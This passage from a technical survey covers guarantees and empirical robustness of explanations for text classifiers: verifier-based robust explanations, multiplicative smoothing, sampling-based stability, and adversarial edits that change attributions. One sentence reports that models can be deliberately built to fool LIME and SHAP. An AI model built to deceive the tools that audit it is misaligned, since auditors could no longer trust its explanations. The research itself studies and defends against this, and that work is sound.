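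For deeper models, Lopardo and colleagues report an experiment rather than a formula. They trained a classifier with six layers and six heads that reached 82% accuracy on IMDB. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's weights and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 using the absolute values of LIME's weights, but one review is little evidence about other texts. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in slides also titled *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, still list skip connections, non-linear steps, further layers and an analysis of Anchors as future work.

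## Which guarantees exist for explanations of deep text models?

Existing guarantees for deep text models each cover one explanation of one prediction. The formulas for the one-layer attention classifier describe what an explainer returns for any text that meets their assumptions, but they do not extend to deep models. For a deep model, a verifier can prove that certain words are sufficient for the prediction, but the computation required grows quickly with the size of the network. Smoothing replaces the model with an average over masked texts, for which a limited form of inclusion stability is easy to prove. Sampling works on the original model, even a transformer, but shows only that exceptions are rare.

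### Optimal robust explanations

A neural network represents each word as a point in embedding space, so a region around that point can represent the permitted changes to the word. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) defines a region B(w) for each word w of a text. A set E of words is a robust explanation if fixing those words keeps the network's predicted class the same however the other words move within their regions. E is therefore a sufficient set under the changes these regions permit.

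Each word also has a cost C(w). An optimal robust explanation is a robust explanation with the lowest total cost, which is the shortest one if all words have the same cost. One always exists because the whole text is a robust explanation.

The region can be a ball of radius ε around the word w, or the smallest box B(w) that contains the k words closest to w in embedding space.

The explanation depends largely on the size of the regions. For the phrase "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the shortest robust explanation at ε = 0.1 is the whole phrase. With very small regions, the prediction stays the same even if every word varies within its region, so the optimal explanation is empty. Suppose that, in the five-token review with a score of 3.5, replacements can lower the contribution of each "good" by at most 0.5, that of "superb" by 1 and that of "slow" by 0.5.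 The score can then fall by at most 3, to 0.5, so no word needs to stay fixed. The empty explanation is correct, but a user can't learn from it which words mattered.

### How the search works

The search keeps a list of sets of words, which is empty at the start, and repeats three steps:

1. Find the cheapest set E that contains at least one word from every set on the list.
2. Ask a verifier whether E is robust. If it is, return E.
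3. Otherwise the verifier supplies a counterexample, an input that keeps E but receives a different class. Add the set of words that the counterexample moved to the list.

The words that a counterexample perturbs form a contrastive set, so every robust explanation must contain at least one of them. E has the lowest cost of any set that contains at least one word from each contrastive set found so far, so if E is robust, no robust explanation has a lower cost.

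With deletion as the permitted change, the search on the five-token review could go as follows. The empty set fails when all four positive tokens are deleted. A single "good" is then among the smallest candidates, but it fails when the other three positive tokens are deleted. The other two "good" tokens fail in the same way. Only "superb" belongs to all four sets now on the list, so it is the next candidate, and the verifier confirms it.

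La Malfa and colleagues found that the search often had trouble finishing when the regions were large, so they added a random search for counterexamples that move few words, since these rule out more candidates. They also tried a second algorithm, which looks directly for the highest-cost set of words that can all move freely. It adds words one at a time and abandons a branch when it cannot beat the best result so far. The words outside the set are the explanation.

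### What a verifier does

A verifier has to cover infinitely many inputs, so it cannot test them one by one. It can instead calculate with ranges. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give an example with three input features whose values are 0, 1 and 1. If the first feature can take any value from 0 to 1 and the other two stay fixed, a hidden neuron that computes 2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 has a value between 3 and 5. Passing such ranges through the network puts the score of class 1 between 15 and 22 and the score of class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features are sufficient for that prediction.

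If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, because the calculated ranges may be wider than the true ones. Exact verifiers avoid this problem for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, but their running time is exponential in the worst case. La Malfa and colleagues used the verifier Marabou, which is fast on fully connected networks, and Neurify, which represents ranges symbolically and is more efficient on convolutional networks.

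### Networks, texts and running times

La Malfa and colleagues used networks with three to six layers and at most about 20,000 parameters, which represented each word by five numbers. BERT has about 17,000 times as many parameters. They explained 40 texts from each of three sentiment datasets. The tweets and the film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank had 10 to 50 words, and the IMDB reviews had 25 to 100. The networks' accuracy was between 0.69 and 0.89.

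The running times for ball-shaped regions show how quickly the problem becomes harder. The paper gives each result as a centre and a spread, apparently the midpoint and half-width of the range. The times are probably in seconds, because the longest would then be just under the paper's two-hour limit.

| ε | Words in the explanation | Longest time, free-set search | Longest time, hitting-set search |
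|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0–10 | 16 | 127 |
| 0.05 | 1–10 | 352 | 675 |
| 0.1 | 5–10 | 5,079 | 7,099 |

The lengths suggest that these inputs had ten words. A tenfold increase in ε made the slowest free-set search about 300 times slower. In most other experiments, La Malfa and colleagues used boxes, which were faster to verify and made the setting easier to interpret.

### Do the regions correspond to edits?

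The certificate covers the original network, and with boxes it covers every combination of replacements from the lists of neighbouring words. For 15 free words with 25 neighbours each, that is about 10²¹ texts. But a box also contains points that correspond to no word. If two neighbours have the coordinates (0, 1) and (1, 0), the box includes (1, 1), which may resemble neither. An explanation can therefore include a word just because a meaningless point in that word's box would change the class. Such an explanation is still sufficient for real replacements, but it may be longer than necessary.

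La Malfa and colleagues trained the embeddings on the sentiment task, which places words of similar sentiment close together, so a word's neighbours are not necessarily synonyms. A strongly positive word can be absent from the explanation because all its permitted replacements are positive too. The certificate also does not cover inserted words, and it covers a deleted word only if the placeholder for that word lies in the region.

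One example has a more obvious problem because its explanations include padding. The text is "strange funny twisted brilliant and macabre", followed by four placeholders to fill the network's ten positions. At ε = 0.05, the five shortest explanations have six tokens each. All of them contain "strange" and "twisted", but also two or three placeholders. The explanations are correct, since the network's output depends on those positions, but no one editing the review would move a placeholder slightly in embedding space.

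Some questions about a prediction need only one call to the verifier. La Malfa and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as names, can change the class. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every robust explanation includes at least one protected word. One can therefore test for bias by fixing all the other words and checking whether the prediction is safe. For the text "Whether or not you are enlightened by any of Derrida", the prediction was not safe at ε = 0.05 when only "Derrida" could vary, so every robust explanation has to include that word. The practical meaning again depends on whether the region contains other names or only points near "Derrida".

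### Anchors under a verifier

La Malfa and colleagues also checked whether Anchors' explanations were robust. Anchors drew its replacement words from a language model, and the verifier used boxes with 15 neighbours for fully connected networks and 25 for convolutional ones.

| Network and dataset | Average precision | Robust anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
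| Fully connected, tweets | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional, film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional, tweets | 0.971 | 5.4% |

These results show that an explanation of a neural network can have high precision and still be far from sufficient. Part of the gap may come from points in the boxes that are not words, which Anchors never samples, but the experiment does not show how much. La Malfa and colleagues point out that Anchors was not designed to give this guarantee. Their search can make an anchor robust by keeping its words and adding as few others as possible.

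### Abstraction and refinement

Verification is slow partly because each explanation requires many checks of the full network. Bassan and colleagues find a minimal sufficient set by dropping features one at a time. To speed up each check, they run it on a smaller network that merges neurons with similar behaviour. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's score, so any set sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original.

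In the example with three features, merging three hidden neurons into one widens the ranges to 12–28 and 31–59. They still do not overlap, so the smaller network is enough to prove that the second and third features are sufficient. If only the third feature is fixed, the ranges are 4–28 and 17–59, and the check is inconclusive. Splitting one neuron off again narrows them to 8–22 and 37–55, which proves that the third feature is sufficient by itself. (The example simplifies the merging rule. The real construction adds an error term to make the ranges valid in general.)

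When a check on the smaller network fails, the algorithm looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature stays in the explanation. Otherwise, the algorithm enlarges the smaller network and checks again. The smaller network starts with 10% of the neurons and grows by another 10% each time. On three image datasets, this reduced the average time per explanation by 36% to 56%, but the slowest dataset still took about 10,000 seconds per image.

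Bassan and colleagues include one language test, on a medical dataset from the annual competition for neural-network verifiers. The new method took 0.66 seconds on average and the standard one 0.71, and both returned explanations averaging 6.67 features. The gain was small because the network has few non-linear units. The permitted changes apply to an embedding of the input sentence, so the features are probably coordinates of that embedding and not words. In that case, the explanation is provably sufficient but does not show which words mattered. The certificate also does not cover the program that computed the embedding from the text.

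### Beyond small networks

Looser bounds can be computed for larger networks. In *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) derive a lower bound on how far chosen words can move in embedding space before the class can change, because the exact distance is impractical to compute. They obtain the bound by enclosing the network's non-linear functions between straight lines. They applied this to convolutional networks with 150 filters and to LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time, with 256 units in each gate. If the bound for a set of words is at least ε, the remaining words are a robust explanation for balls of radius ε.

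These balls also contain points that correspond to no meaningful text, as La Malfa and colleagues note. For some IMDB reviews, however, the bound for a convolutional network was larger than the whole embedding space, so no single-word replacement could change the class, whether or not it made sense. In this rare case, it does not matter how well the region matches real edits. The result is of little use as an explanation, though, because it shows only that all the other words together are sufficient.

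None of these text experiments certifies a transformer from its input words to its prediction. Attention is hard for range-based methods because its weights depend on one another. Suppose two tokens each have a value of 2, and each attention weight can lie between 0.25 and 0.75. The weights must add up to 1, so the weighted average is always 2, but a calculation that treats the weights as independent gives a range from 1 to 3. In a deep transformer, such errors would accumulate across layers. Softmax is also not piecewise linear, so exact verifiers for piecewise-linear networks do not apply directly.

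### Multiplicative smoothing

Xue and colleagues avoid analysing the network's internals. They replace the original classifier h with an average of its outputs on randomly masked texts:

f(S) = average of h(S ∩ K),

where S is a set of tokens and K is a random set that contains each token of the document with probability λ. The smoothed classifier f is the one that makes predictions and receives explanations. Xue and colleagues call the method multiplicative smoothing because it multiplies each token by 0 or 1. The usual method, adding random noise, could let the model see part of a token that the explanation leaves out.

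Adding one token to S changes each class probability of f by at most λ. We can compare the two versions of the text under the same random K. If K leaves out the new token, the masked texts are identical and h gives the same output. If K contains the token, which happens with probability λ, each class probability from h changes by at most 1. The average over K therefore changes by at most λ. If r tokens are added, K contains at least one of them with probability at most rλ, so the change is at most rλ.

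Write "gap" for the difference between the two highest class probabilities. Adding r tokens can lower the highest by rλ and raise the other by rλ, so the predicted class cannot change as long as 2rλ is smaller than the gap. This gives the certified radius

r = gap / (2λ).

With λ = 1/8 and class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.8/0.25 = 3.2, so the certificate covers three tokens. The radius is incremental if the probability gap is measured with only the explanation as input. The same argument applied to removed tokens, with the gap measured on the whole document, gives a decremental radius.

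The proof holds only if the average is exact. With independent masks, a document of n tokens would require 2ⁿ runs of h. Xue and colleagues instead use masks that depend on each other, which reduces the number of runs to 64 in most experiments. The simplest version for λ = 1/8 needs only eight runs. It assigns each token to one of eight groups, runs the model on each group separately and averages the results. Adding a token changes the text of only one group, so it can change the average by at most 1/8.

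### The price of a larger radius

The gap is never more than 1, so the radius is never more than 1/(2λ). This limit is one token for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. In the version with eight groups, the limit for λ = 1/8 is four because four added tokens can reverse four groups and produce a tie, even if all eight groups support the same class with certainty. Independent masks would raise this limit to five, because the chance of keeping at least one of five added tokens is 1 − (7/8)⁵ = 0.49, still below one half, but the exact average would then require too much computation.

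At λ = 1/8, the underlying model receives only one token in eight. For an explanation of ten tokens, independent masks would leave the model with no text in about a quarter of the runs. This makes a large incremental radius hard to achieve, because the model has to make a confident prediction from almost no text. In an image experiment, Xue and colleagues found that decremental radii were larger than incremental ones for this reason.

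Full inclusion stability is even harder to guarantee. Even if the incremental and decremental radii are both four, they cover every case only if at most nine tokens lie outside the explanation. If the explanation contains a quarter of the document's tokens, the document can have at most twelve tokens.

Smoothing can also change the prediction. For the five-token review, let h output 1 for a positive score and 0 otherwise. With independent masks and λ = 1/8, about half of the masked copies are empty reviews, for which h outputs 0. The smoothed probability of the positive class is 0.38, so f classifies the review as negative although h classifies it as positive. A certificate for f would then apply to an explanation of the opposite prediction.

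### Smoothing RoBERTa

Xue and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa with the sentiment task from TweetEval, a collection of tweet classification tasks. They trained a separate model for each λ on randomly masked texts to make masked inputs more familiar to it. The paper describes λ as the share of tokens removed in training, but its reason for adding more heavily masked copies makes sense only if λ is the share kept. They obtained non-trivial certificates for explanations from LIME, SHAP and two gradient methods.

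Accuracy fell as λ decreased, but less for RoBERTa and an image transformer than for ResNet50, an older type of image network. Xue and colleagues describe the loss as small, but the same group states in a later paper that the smaller values of λ significantly reduce accuracy. The difference matters in practice because only values of λ up to 1/2 certify even one token.

The certified radius is also probably smaller than the true one. In an image experiment, Xue and colleagues searched for added features that would change the prediction, and often found none until they had added up to half of the input. Such a search can miss exceptions, so the true radius may be smaller than it suggests. The theorem uses the largest possible effect of a token on any text, while most tokens have much smaller effects on the text being explained.

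The permitted changes are adding or removing the document's own tokens, not replacing "good" with "bad" or inserting a new "not". Most of the intermediate texts are fragments that no one would write, so the guarantee mainly concerns how much of the original context one can restore around an explanation.

### Estimating stability by sampling

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, drop the requirement that no exception exists. For an explanation S they define the stability rate

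τ_r = P(c(z) = c(S)),

where z is a document chosen uniformly from all those that add at most r of the remaining tokens to S. The method draws N such documents, runs the classifier on each and reports the share that keep the class. By Hoeffding's inequality, this share is within ε of τ_r with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²).

A sample of 738 is enough to keep the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. This number does not depend on text length or model size. The method needs only outputs, so it certifies the original classifier and works for any explainer at any radius.

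Jin and colleagues also state a version for incremental stability, which they call hard stability. If all N samples keep the class and N ≥ log(δ)/log(1 − ε), then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of exceptions is at most ε. With ε = δ = 0.05, this takes 59 samples. The name is too strong, because the result does not rule out exceptions.

Suppose an explanation contains 10 tokens of a 200-token review, and one of the other 190 tokens reverses the prediction whenever it is present. With r = 5, about 2.6% of the possible additions include that token, so the stability rate is 0.97. A set of 59 samples would miss it entirely about one time in five. The sampling theorem still holds because 2.6% is less than 5%, but a user who adds that token will see the prediction change. When smoothing gives a certificate, it rules out any such token.

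A worst-case guarantee for up to five added tokens also covers one added token, but a stability rate for five may not hold for one. If the explanation in the five-token review is the single token "good", the only addition that changes the class is "slow" by itself. The stability rate is then 0.80 for r = 1, 0.91 for r = 2, 0.93 for r = 3 and 0.94 for r = 4, rising because larger radii include more combinations that leave the class unchanged. At r = 4, where z can contain any selection of the other tokens, the rate equals the precision that Anchors assigns to the same set.

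The definition compares z with the explanation, not the whole document, so a stable explanation can support the wrong class. In the five-token review, the classifier labels "slow" alone as negative, and adding one of the other four tokens changes that label only if the token is "superb". The stability rate of "slow" for r = 1 is 0.80, the same as for "good". One should therefore also check that the explanation reproduces the original prediction.

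### What the sampling experiments found

Jin and colleagues applied the method to image models and to RoBERTa on six TweetEval tasks with 10,653 texts. Each explanation was the quarter of the tokens or image patches that an explainer ranked highest. Sampling gave useful guarantees at radii where smoothing gives none. On images, LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates, and every explainer did better than a random selection. On RoBERTa, the explainers were harder to distinguish. A high rate on text is weak evidence for a particular explainer, because the classifier may be insensitive to the added tokens.

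Jin and colleagues also combined sampling with mild smoothing, where λ is at least 1/2. They tested this with randomly selected explanations on 200 tweets of at least 40 tokens. Smoothing generally raised the stability rate, and RoBERTa benefited more than the image transformer. Accuracy declined gradually for both transformers, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the random masking used to train these models.

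The paper explains the improvement by writing the classifier's score as a sum of terms, each of which counts only if every token in some set T is present. Smoothing multiplies the term for T by λ^|T|, so it weakens combinations of many tokens the most. If a review contains "very" and "good" once each and λ = 1/2, smoothing lowers the output of the rule that requires both words from 1 to 1/4. The output becomes less sensitive to single tokens, but it also falls below the threshold of 1/2, so the smoothed rule classifies the review as negative.

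The theorem of Jin and colleagues captures only the benefit of smoothing. If the original classifier's stability rate has a bound of the form 1 − Q/γ, the smoothed classifier's bound is 1 − λQ/γ, where Q depends on the sizes of the terms and γ is the distance between the score and the decision boundary. Both bounds use the same γ, although smoothing usually changes it. For a linear score with no intercept and a threshold of 0, smoothing multiplies both the effect of every token and the distance to the boundary by λ, so the stability rate does not change. The theorem therefore only partly explains the improvement found experimentally on RoBERTa.

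## How do explanations of deep text models behave without a guarantee?

Without a guarantee, one can only measure how explanations behave on particular models and texts. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups edited a few words of a text and compared the explanations before and after. Edits that left the prediction unchanged often changed the attribution almost completely. This does not prove the explainer wrong, because the model may have relied on different words in the two versions.

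Most of the transformers in these experiments were small versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with 109 to 125 million parameters. The language models in use in 2026 are far larger, so the numbers may not hold for them.

### Edits that keep the prediction

In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) trained three transformers, a convolutional network and two LSTMs, one of them with attention, on five datasets of news articles, film reviews, Yelp reviews and fake news. They explained the predictions with saliency maps, which use the size of the gradient for each token, Integrated Gradients and, for models that had them, attention weights. They then replaced up to 40% of the words in a text, looking for replacements that kept the predicted class but changed the attributions as much as possible, and measured the Pearson correlation between the original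 and new attributions.

These edits lowered the correlation further than random synonyms did for every model, dataset and explainer. In one news text, the model's probability for the class "World" went from 0.99 to 0.97, while the correlation between the Integrated Gradients attributions fell to −0.07. In a film review where "excitement" became "arousal" and "power" became "wattage", the correlation was 0.18. The similarity between the original and edited texts, measured with a sentence encoder, was above 0.7 in most cases. That is a loose standard, however. The edits to the news text included replacing "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", which is not a synonym.

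No architecture was clearly more robust than the others under saliency maps or Integrated Gradients. Attention weights changed less in transformers than in the LSTM. Within BERT, they changed more in later layers than in earlier ones, perhaps because each layer mixes in more information from the surrounding words. Edits chosen for one model and explainer also affected others, though less. With about 10% of the words changed, some of these transferred edits lowered the average correlation by roughly 0.4 more than random edits did.

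In the second study, Ivankay and colleagues used replacements that fit the context better and reported the ratio of attribution change to text change, accumulated over all edit sizes. They tested 16 combinations of model and explainer on each dataset. For most combinations, the new search raised the ratio over the old one by 30% to 50% when they measured text change with sentence encoders, and by 50% to 150% when they used perplexity. By this measure, the first study had underestimated how fragile the explanations were.

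Part of that rise comes from smaller changes to the text, not larger changes to the explanation. The ratio is also sensitive to the encoder because its denominator is very small. In the earlier "delete key" example, an encoder that rated the similarity at 0.96 instead of 0.98 would have roughly halved the ratio of 30. Comparisons between models under one encoder are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

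### Medical texts and a training defence

In *DARE* (2023), Ivankay and colleagues repeated the measurement on three medical datasets: patients' drug reviews, cancer research abstracts, and hospital discharge summaries averaging 2,500 words. The classifiers were transformers, two of them pretrained on biomedical or clinical text. In one drug review, replacing "happier" with "anything" in the phrase "much better or happier" reversed many of the attributions, although the model still predicted the same rating with a probability of 1.0. The cosine similarity between the attributions before and after the replacement was −0.32.

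The study also tested two ways of training a classifier so that its explanations change less. Adversarial training adds edited texts that are hard to classify correctly to the training data. The other method, FAR, also penalises the classifier when an edit changes its Integrated Gradients attributions. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the attributions of the original and edited texts, where 1 means the attributions agree up to scale.

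| Dataset and training | Saliency | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer abstracts, standard | 0.67 | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Cancer abstracts, adversarial | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Cancer abstracts, FAR | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Drug reviews, standard | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Drug reviews, adversarial | 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Drug reviews, FAR | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
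| Discharge summaries, standard | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries, adversarial | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.76 |

(DeepLIFT compares the network's internal values on the text with those on a neutral reference input.)

The cosine similarities in the table are biased in favour of saliency and attention, which look much more robust than the other two explainers. Attention weights are never negative, and neither are saliency values when they record only the size of the gradient. Two unrelated lists of positive numbers can have a high cosine similarity, about 0.75 if the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A value of 0.66 for attention is therefore weak evidence of stability. Integrated Gradients values can have either sign, so a similarity of 0.06 does mean that the two attributions have almost nothing in common.

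Comparisons within a column avoid this problem, and FAR did best in every column where the study reports it. It also helped with explainers that the training did not use. Ivankay and colleagues say that FAR lowered the ratio of attribution change to text change by 40% to 60%, but their figures range from 38% for DeepLIFT on the cancer abstracts to 76% for Integrated Gradients on the drug reviews.

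FAR used the same kind of search for edits in training and testing, so the result may not extend to edits that a different search would find. The penalty also favors stable attributions whether or not they are faithful. A classifier could lower the penalty by changing its gradients while still relying on the same words.

### Edits that change the prediction

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, turned the test around. If a small edit makes the model change its prediction, they argue, its reasoning must have changed, so a faithful explanation should change too. They call the size of that change adversarial sensitivity and measure it by

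distance = (1 − τ)/2,

where τ is a rank correlation between the two attributions, adapted to texts with different tokens. The distance is 0 if the order of the tokens stays the same, 0.5 if the two orders are unrelated and 1 if the order reverses.

They tested six explainers on BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using SST-2 (film-review sentences), AG News and a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech. They edited the texts by replacing words, by altering characters, or by changing names, places or numbers. The table gives the distance for BERT, averaged over the three kinds of edit, next to comprehensiveness (compr.), a common deletion test.

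| Explainer | SST-2: distance | SST-2: compr. | AG News: distance | AG News: compr. | Tweets: distance | Tweets: compr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| SHAP | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradient × Input | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Integrated Gradient | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
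| Gradient | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.78 |

(The usual definition of Integrated Gradients already multiplies by the input, so "Integrated Gradient × Input" is probably the method that other papers call Integrated Gradients.)

The order of the top four explainers varies by dataset, but Integrated Gradient is always fifth and Gradient last. The same two are at the bottom for DistilBERT. Manna and Sett also combined the three kinds of edit into one ranking for BERT on SST-2 and compared it with a ranking from three deletion tests. The order under adversarial sensitivity is Integrated Gradient × Input, LIME, SHAP, Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradient and Gradient. Under the deletion tests it is LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradient × Input, Gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradient. Eleven of the fifteen pairs of explainers are in the same order in both rankings. Two of the four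 disagreements involve Gradient, which is last under adversarial sensitivity and fourth under the deletion tests.

On SST-2, changes to names, places and numbers apparently altered under 1% of the predictions, so the averages for these edits come from very few texts. The hate-speech classifiers were right on only 52% and 54% of the tweets, hardly better than guessing between two classes.

A more serious difficulty is that the explained class changes along with the prediction. In an invented linear classifier with an intercept of −1, "good" adds 4 to the score, "slow" subtracts 3 and "film" adds 1. The text "good film, slow" scores 1 and is positive. If "movie" subtracts 1 because of an accident in the training data, "good movie, slow" scores −1 and is negative. Ranked as evidence for the predicted class, the words are ordered good, film, slow in the first text and slow, movie, good in the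 second. The order has reversed, so the distance is 1, even though the contributions of "good" and "slow" to the score are unchanged. If both explanations referred to the positive class, or reported only the sizes of the contributions, the distance would be 0.

Manna and Sett define an attribution as a token's importance for the prediction made on that text, so the predicted class switches in their experiments too. This probably explains why many distances are so far above 0.5. A distance of 0.86, which LIME reached on SST-2, means the order was strongly reversed. The switch would also explain why distances are smaller on AG News, which has four classes, so evidence for a new class is not simply evidence against the old one. Gradient may score so low only because it usually reports sizes without signs. Integrated Gradient, with distances between 0.50 and 0.58, does about as well as a random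 ranking would.

A faithful explanation of a classifier's score may stay almost the same while the score crosses the threshold, as the linear classifier shows. The test is therefore not a necessary condition for faithfulness when an explanation describes the score, although Manna and Sett present it as one.

Deletion tests can also favour some explainers over others. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that such tests measure how closely an explainer resembles the test's own way of removing words. They compared three explainers on a BERT model for SST-2, and each scored highest under a different test. Leave-one-out, which deletes words, scored highest when the test deleted words (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466 for the others). Marg, which averages over replacements suggested by BERT, scored highest when the test used such replacements (0.391,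 against 0.378 and 0.324). HEDGE, which uses padding, scored highest when the test replaced unimportant words with padding (0.978, against 0.935 and 0.928). LIME and SHAP hide words, so their high comprehensiveness in the table may partly reflect the same advantage.

### Is the model or the explainer at fault?

Ivankay and colleagues concluded from the first study that the explanations lacked faithfulness. Ju and colleagues object to this kind of inference, because a changed attribution may correctly reflect a change in the model's reasoning. They point out that keeping the same predicted class is a very weak constraint. A two-class model that reasoned at random would keep its prediction half the time.

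Even exact attributions can fail the test, as the decision tree showed earlier. The linear classifier is another example. In the five-token review, the tokens add 1, 1, 1, 2 and −1 to its score. If "superb" is replaced with "splendid", a word the classifier does not know, that token adds 0 instead of 2. The score falls from 3.5 to 1.5 and the prediction stays positive, but the correlation between the two exact attributions is only 0.61.

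To show that this also happens in neural networks, Ju and colleagues built a model in two stages. The first stage selects some words, and the second classifies the text from those words alone, so anyone can see which words the prediction could depend on. On SST-2, the model kept 20% of the words and reached 85.6% accuracy. They then looked for edits that preserved the meaning and the prediction but changed the selection. They measured the overlap between the selections before and after an edit by the F1 score, which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no words in common, and counted synonyms as the same word.

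With 10% of the words edited, the average overlap between the two selections was 0.32, and in 31.8% of the sentences they shared no words. With 20% edited, the overlap was 0.18, and in half of the sentences they shared no words. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the model kept 40% of the words and the overlap was between 0.37 and 0.52.

In these cases an explainer that returned the same words for both texts would have been wrong. But a sentence in SST-2 has 19 words on average, so the model selects only about four, and it may switch easily between words when any of them would have been enough. An ordinary BERT classifier reads every word and may be less erratic. The experiment shows that the objection can be right, but not how much of the fragility in ordinary models it explains.

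A good test of an explainer needs a model whose reasoning is visible on both the original and the edited text. One could run LIME or Integrated Gradients on the two-stage model and separate the edits that change the selection from those that do not. If the selection stays the same but the explainer highlights different words, including words outside the selection, the explanation is wrong. If the selection changes but the explanation does not, the explainer has missed the change. Ju and colleagues had the model for this test but did not run explainers on it. For explainers that estimate Shapley values, one could also compute the exact values on short texts, which takes 1,024 queries for ten words. If the exact values change as much as the estimates do, the change comes from the model's outputs, not from estimation error.

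Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, compared noise in the word embeddings, which passes through the model, with noise added directly to the output probabilities, which bypasses it. They tested a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT on four datasets, and explained the predictions with LIME and two methods that estimate Shapley values. The word rankings diverged clearly as the embedding noise increased, but output noise left the rankings and the top five words unchanged at every level. They concluded that the model is the more likely source of fragile explanations.

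The second result looks suspiciously stable. The strongest noise had a variance of 1, which is very large for a probability. If each altered copy of the text had received its own noise, 200 copies would have left a random error of roughly 0.14 in each LIME weight, enough to reorder many words. The rankings can stay fixed if all copies of a text receive the same noise. This multiplies every probability by one constant and adds another, so all the weights change by the same factor and keep their order. In that case the experiment would give the same result for any explainer that is linear in the model's output, however unreliable it was.

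A simulation in the same paper provides better evidence. It measured the condition number of LIME's linear regression, which indicates how much the fit can amplify errors in the outputs. The condition number was below 7 in all 500 runs with 200 copies of a 20-word text, and mostly below 13 for texts of up to 40 words. The usual limit for a stable regression is 30, so LIME's regression step is unlikely to cause large changes by itself. The simulation does not cover gradient explainers, which Ivankay and colleagues mainly tested.

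The training results in *DARE* also suggest that the stability of explanations depends partly on the model, because the explainers became more stable when only the model changed. Adversarial training is the more informative case, since it does not target attributions directly. It raised the similarity for Integrated Gradients from 0.06 to 0.46 on the cancer abstracts but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. Ju and colleagues recommend testing explainers on models trained to resist such edits and excluding low-confidence predictions, so that the model's reasoning is less likely to change.

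Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can also be deliberately built to mislead perturbation-based explainers such as LIME and SHAP.

### Large language models

A large language model usually generates text instead of choosing a class, so an explainer attributes a generated token, or a number computed from the response, to parts of the prompt. Responses are often sampled randomly, which adds a source of instability that the older classifiers did not have. *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that some of the Shapley axioms can then fail. For example, if a word has no influence on the model, but the call with it happens to give 0.70 and the call without it 0.64, the word gets credit for the difference. Storing the first result for each selection of words makes repeated calculations consistent but does not remove this error.

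*Shapley in Context* (2026) explains a language model's assessments of financial text and measures how stable the explanations are from run to run on the same text. The ranking of the attributions was very stable between calls when their averages were far apart, but attributions of similar size sometimes changed places.

Two papers test how explanations respond to changes in the prompt. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) tests a new method, RISE (not the older explainer of the same name mentioned earlier), under duplication, paraphrasing and reordering. Its rankings remained similar on average, with modest variation under paraphrasing. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports tests on Phi-3 medium, a Microsoft language model from 2024. HETA's token rankings changed less than those of the compared methods when a sentence switched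 between active and passive voice, and HETA was also the least sensitive to small perturbations. Each paper's results favour the method it introduces, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Other recent experiments still use the older models. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) scores the stability of explanations on original and paraphrased reviews. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT all scored lower on the paraphrases. The drop was generally 9% to 14% for BERT and RoBERTa. On the SST-2 test set, BERT's score fell from 0.110 to 0.095.

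*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) keeps the text fixed and changes the model. Ten copies of DistilBERT with slightly different attention weights each ranked the tokens of a sentence, and the average correlation between their rankings was 0.64. For 88% of neighbouring token pairs, the order flipped in more than a tenth of the comparisons. When the copies differed through fine-tuning, only 14.5% of the pairs were unstable. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and attention weights are a poor measure of contribution.

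Some instability therefore persists under paraphrasing and repeated calls, but it is mostly mild. These experiments mainly tested ordinary rewording, random sampling and altered weights, whereas Ivankay and colleagues searched for the most damaging edit. A few edits could still completely change an explanation that is stable on average under paraphrasing, so the results do not show whether larger models are less vulnerable to such edits.

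## Does success on an interpretable classifier carry over to a deep model?

Success on an interpretable classifier does not by itself show that an explainer will work on a deep model. The usual argument for such tests concerns failure:

1. For an interpretable classifier, we can read off what a correct explanation would be.
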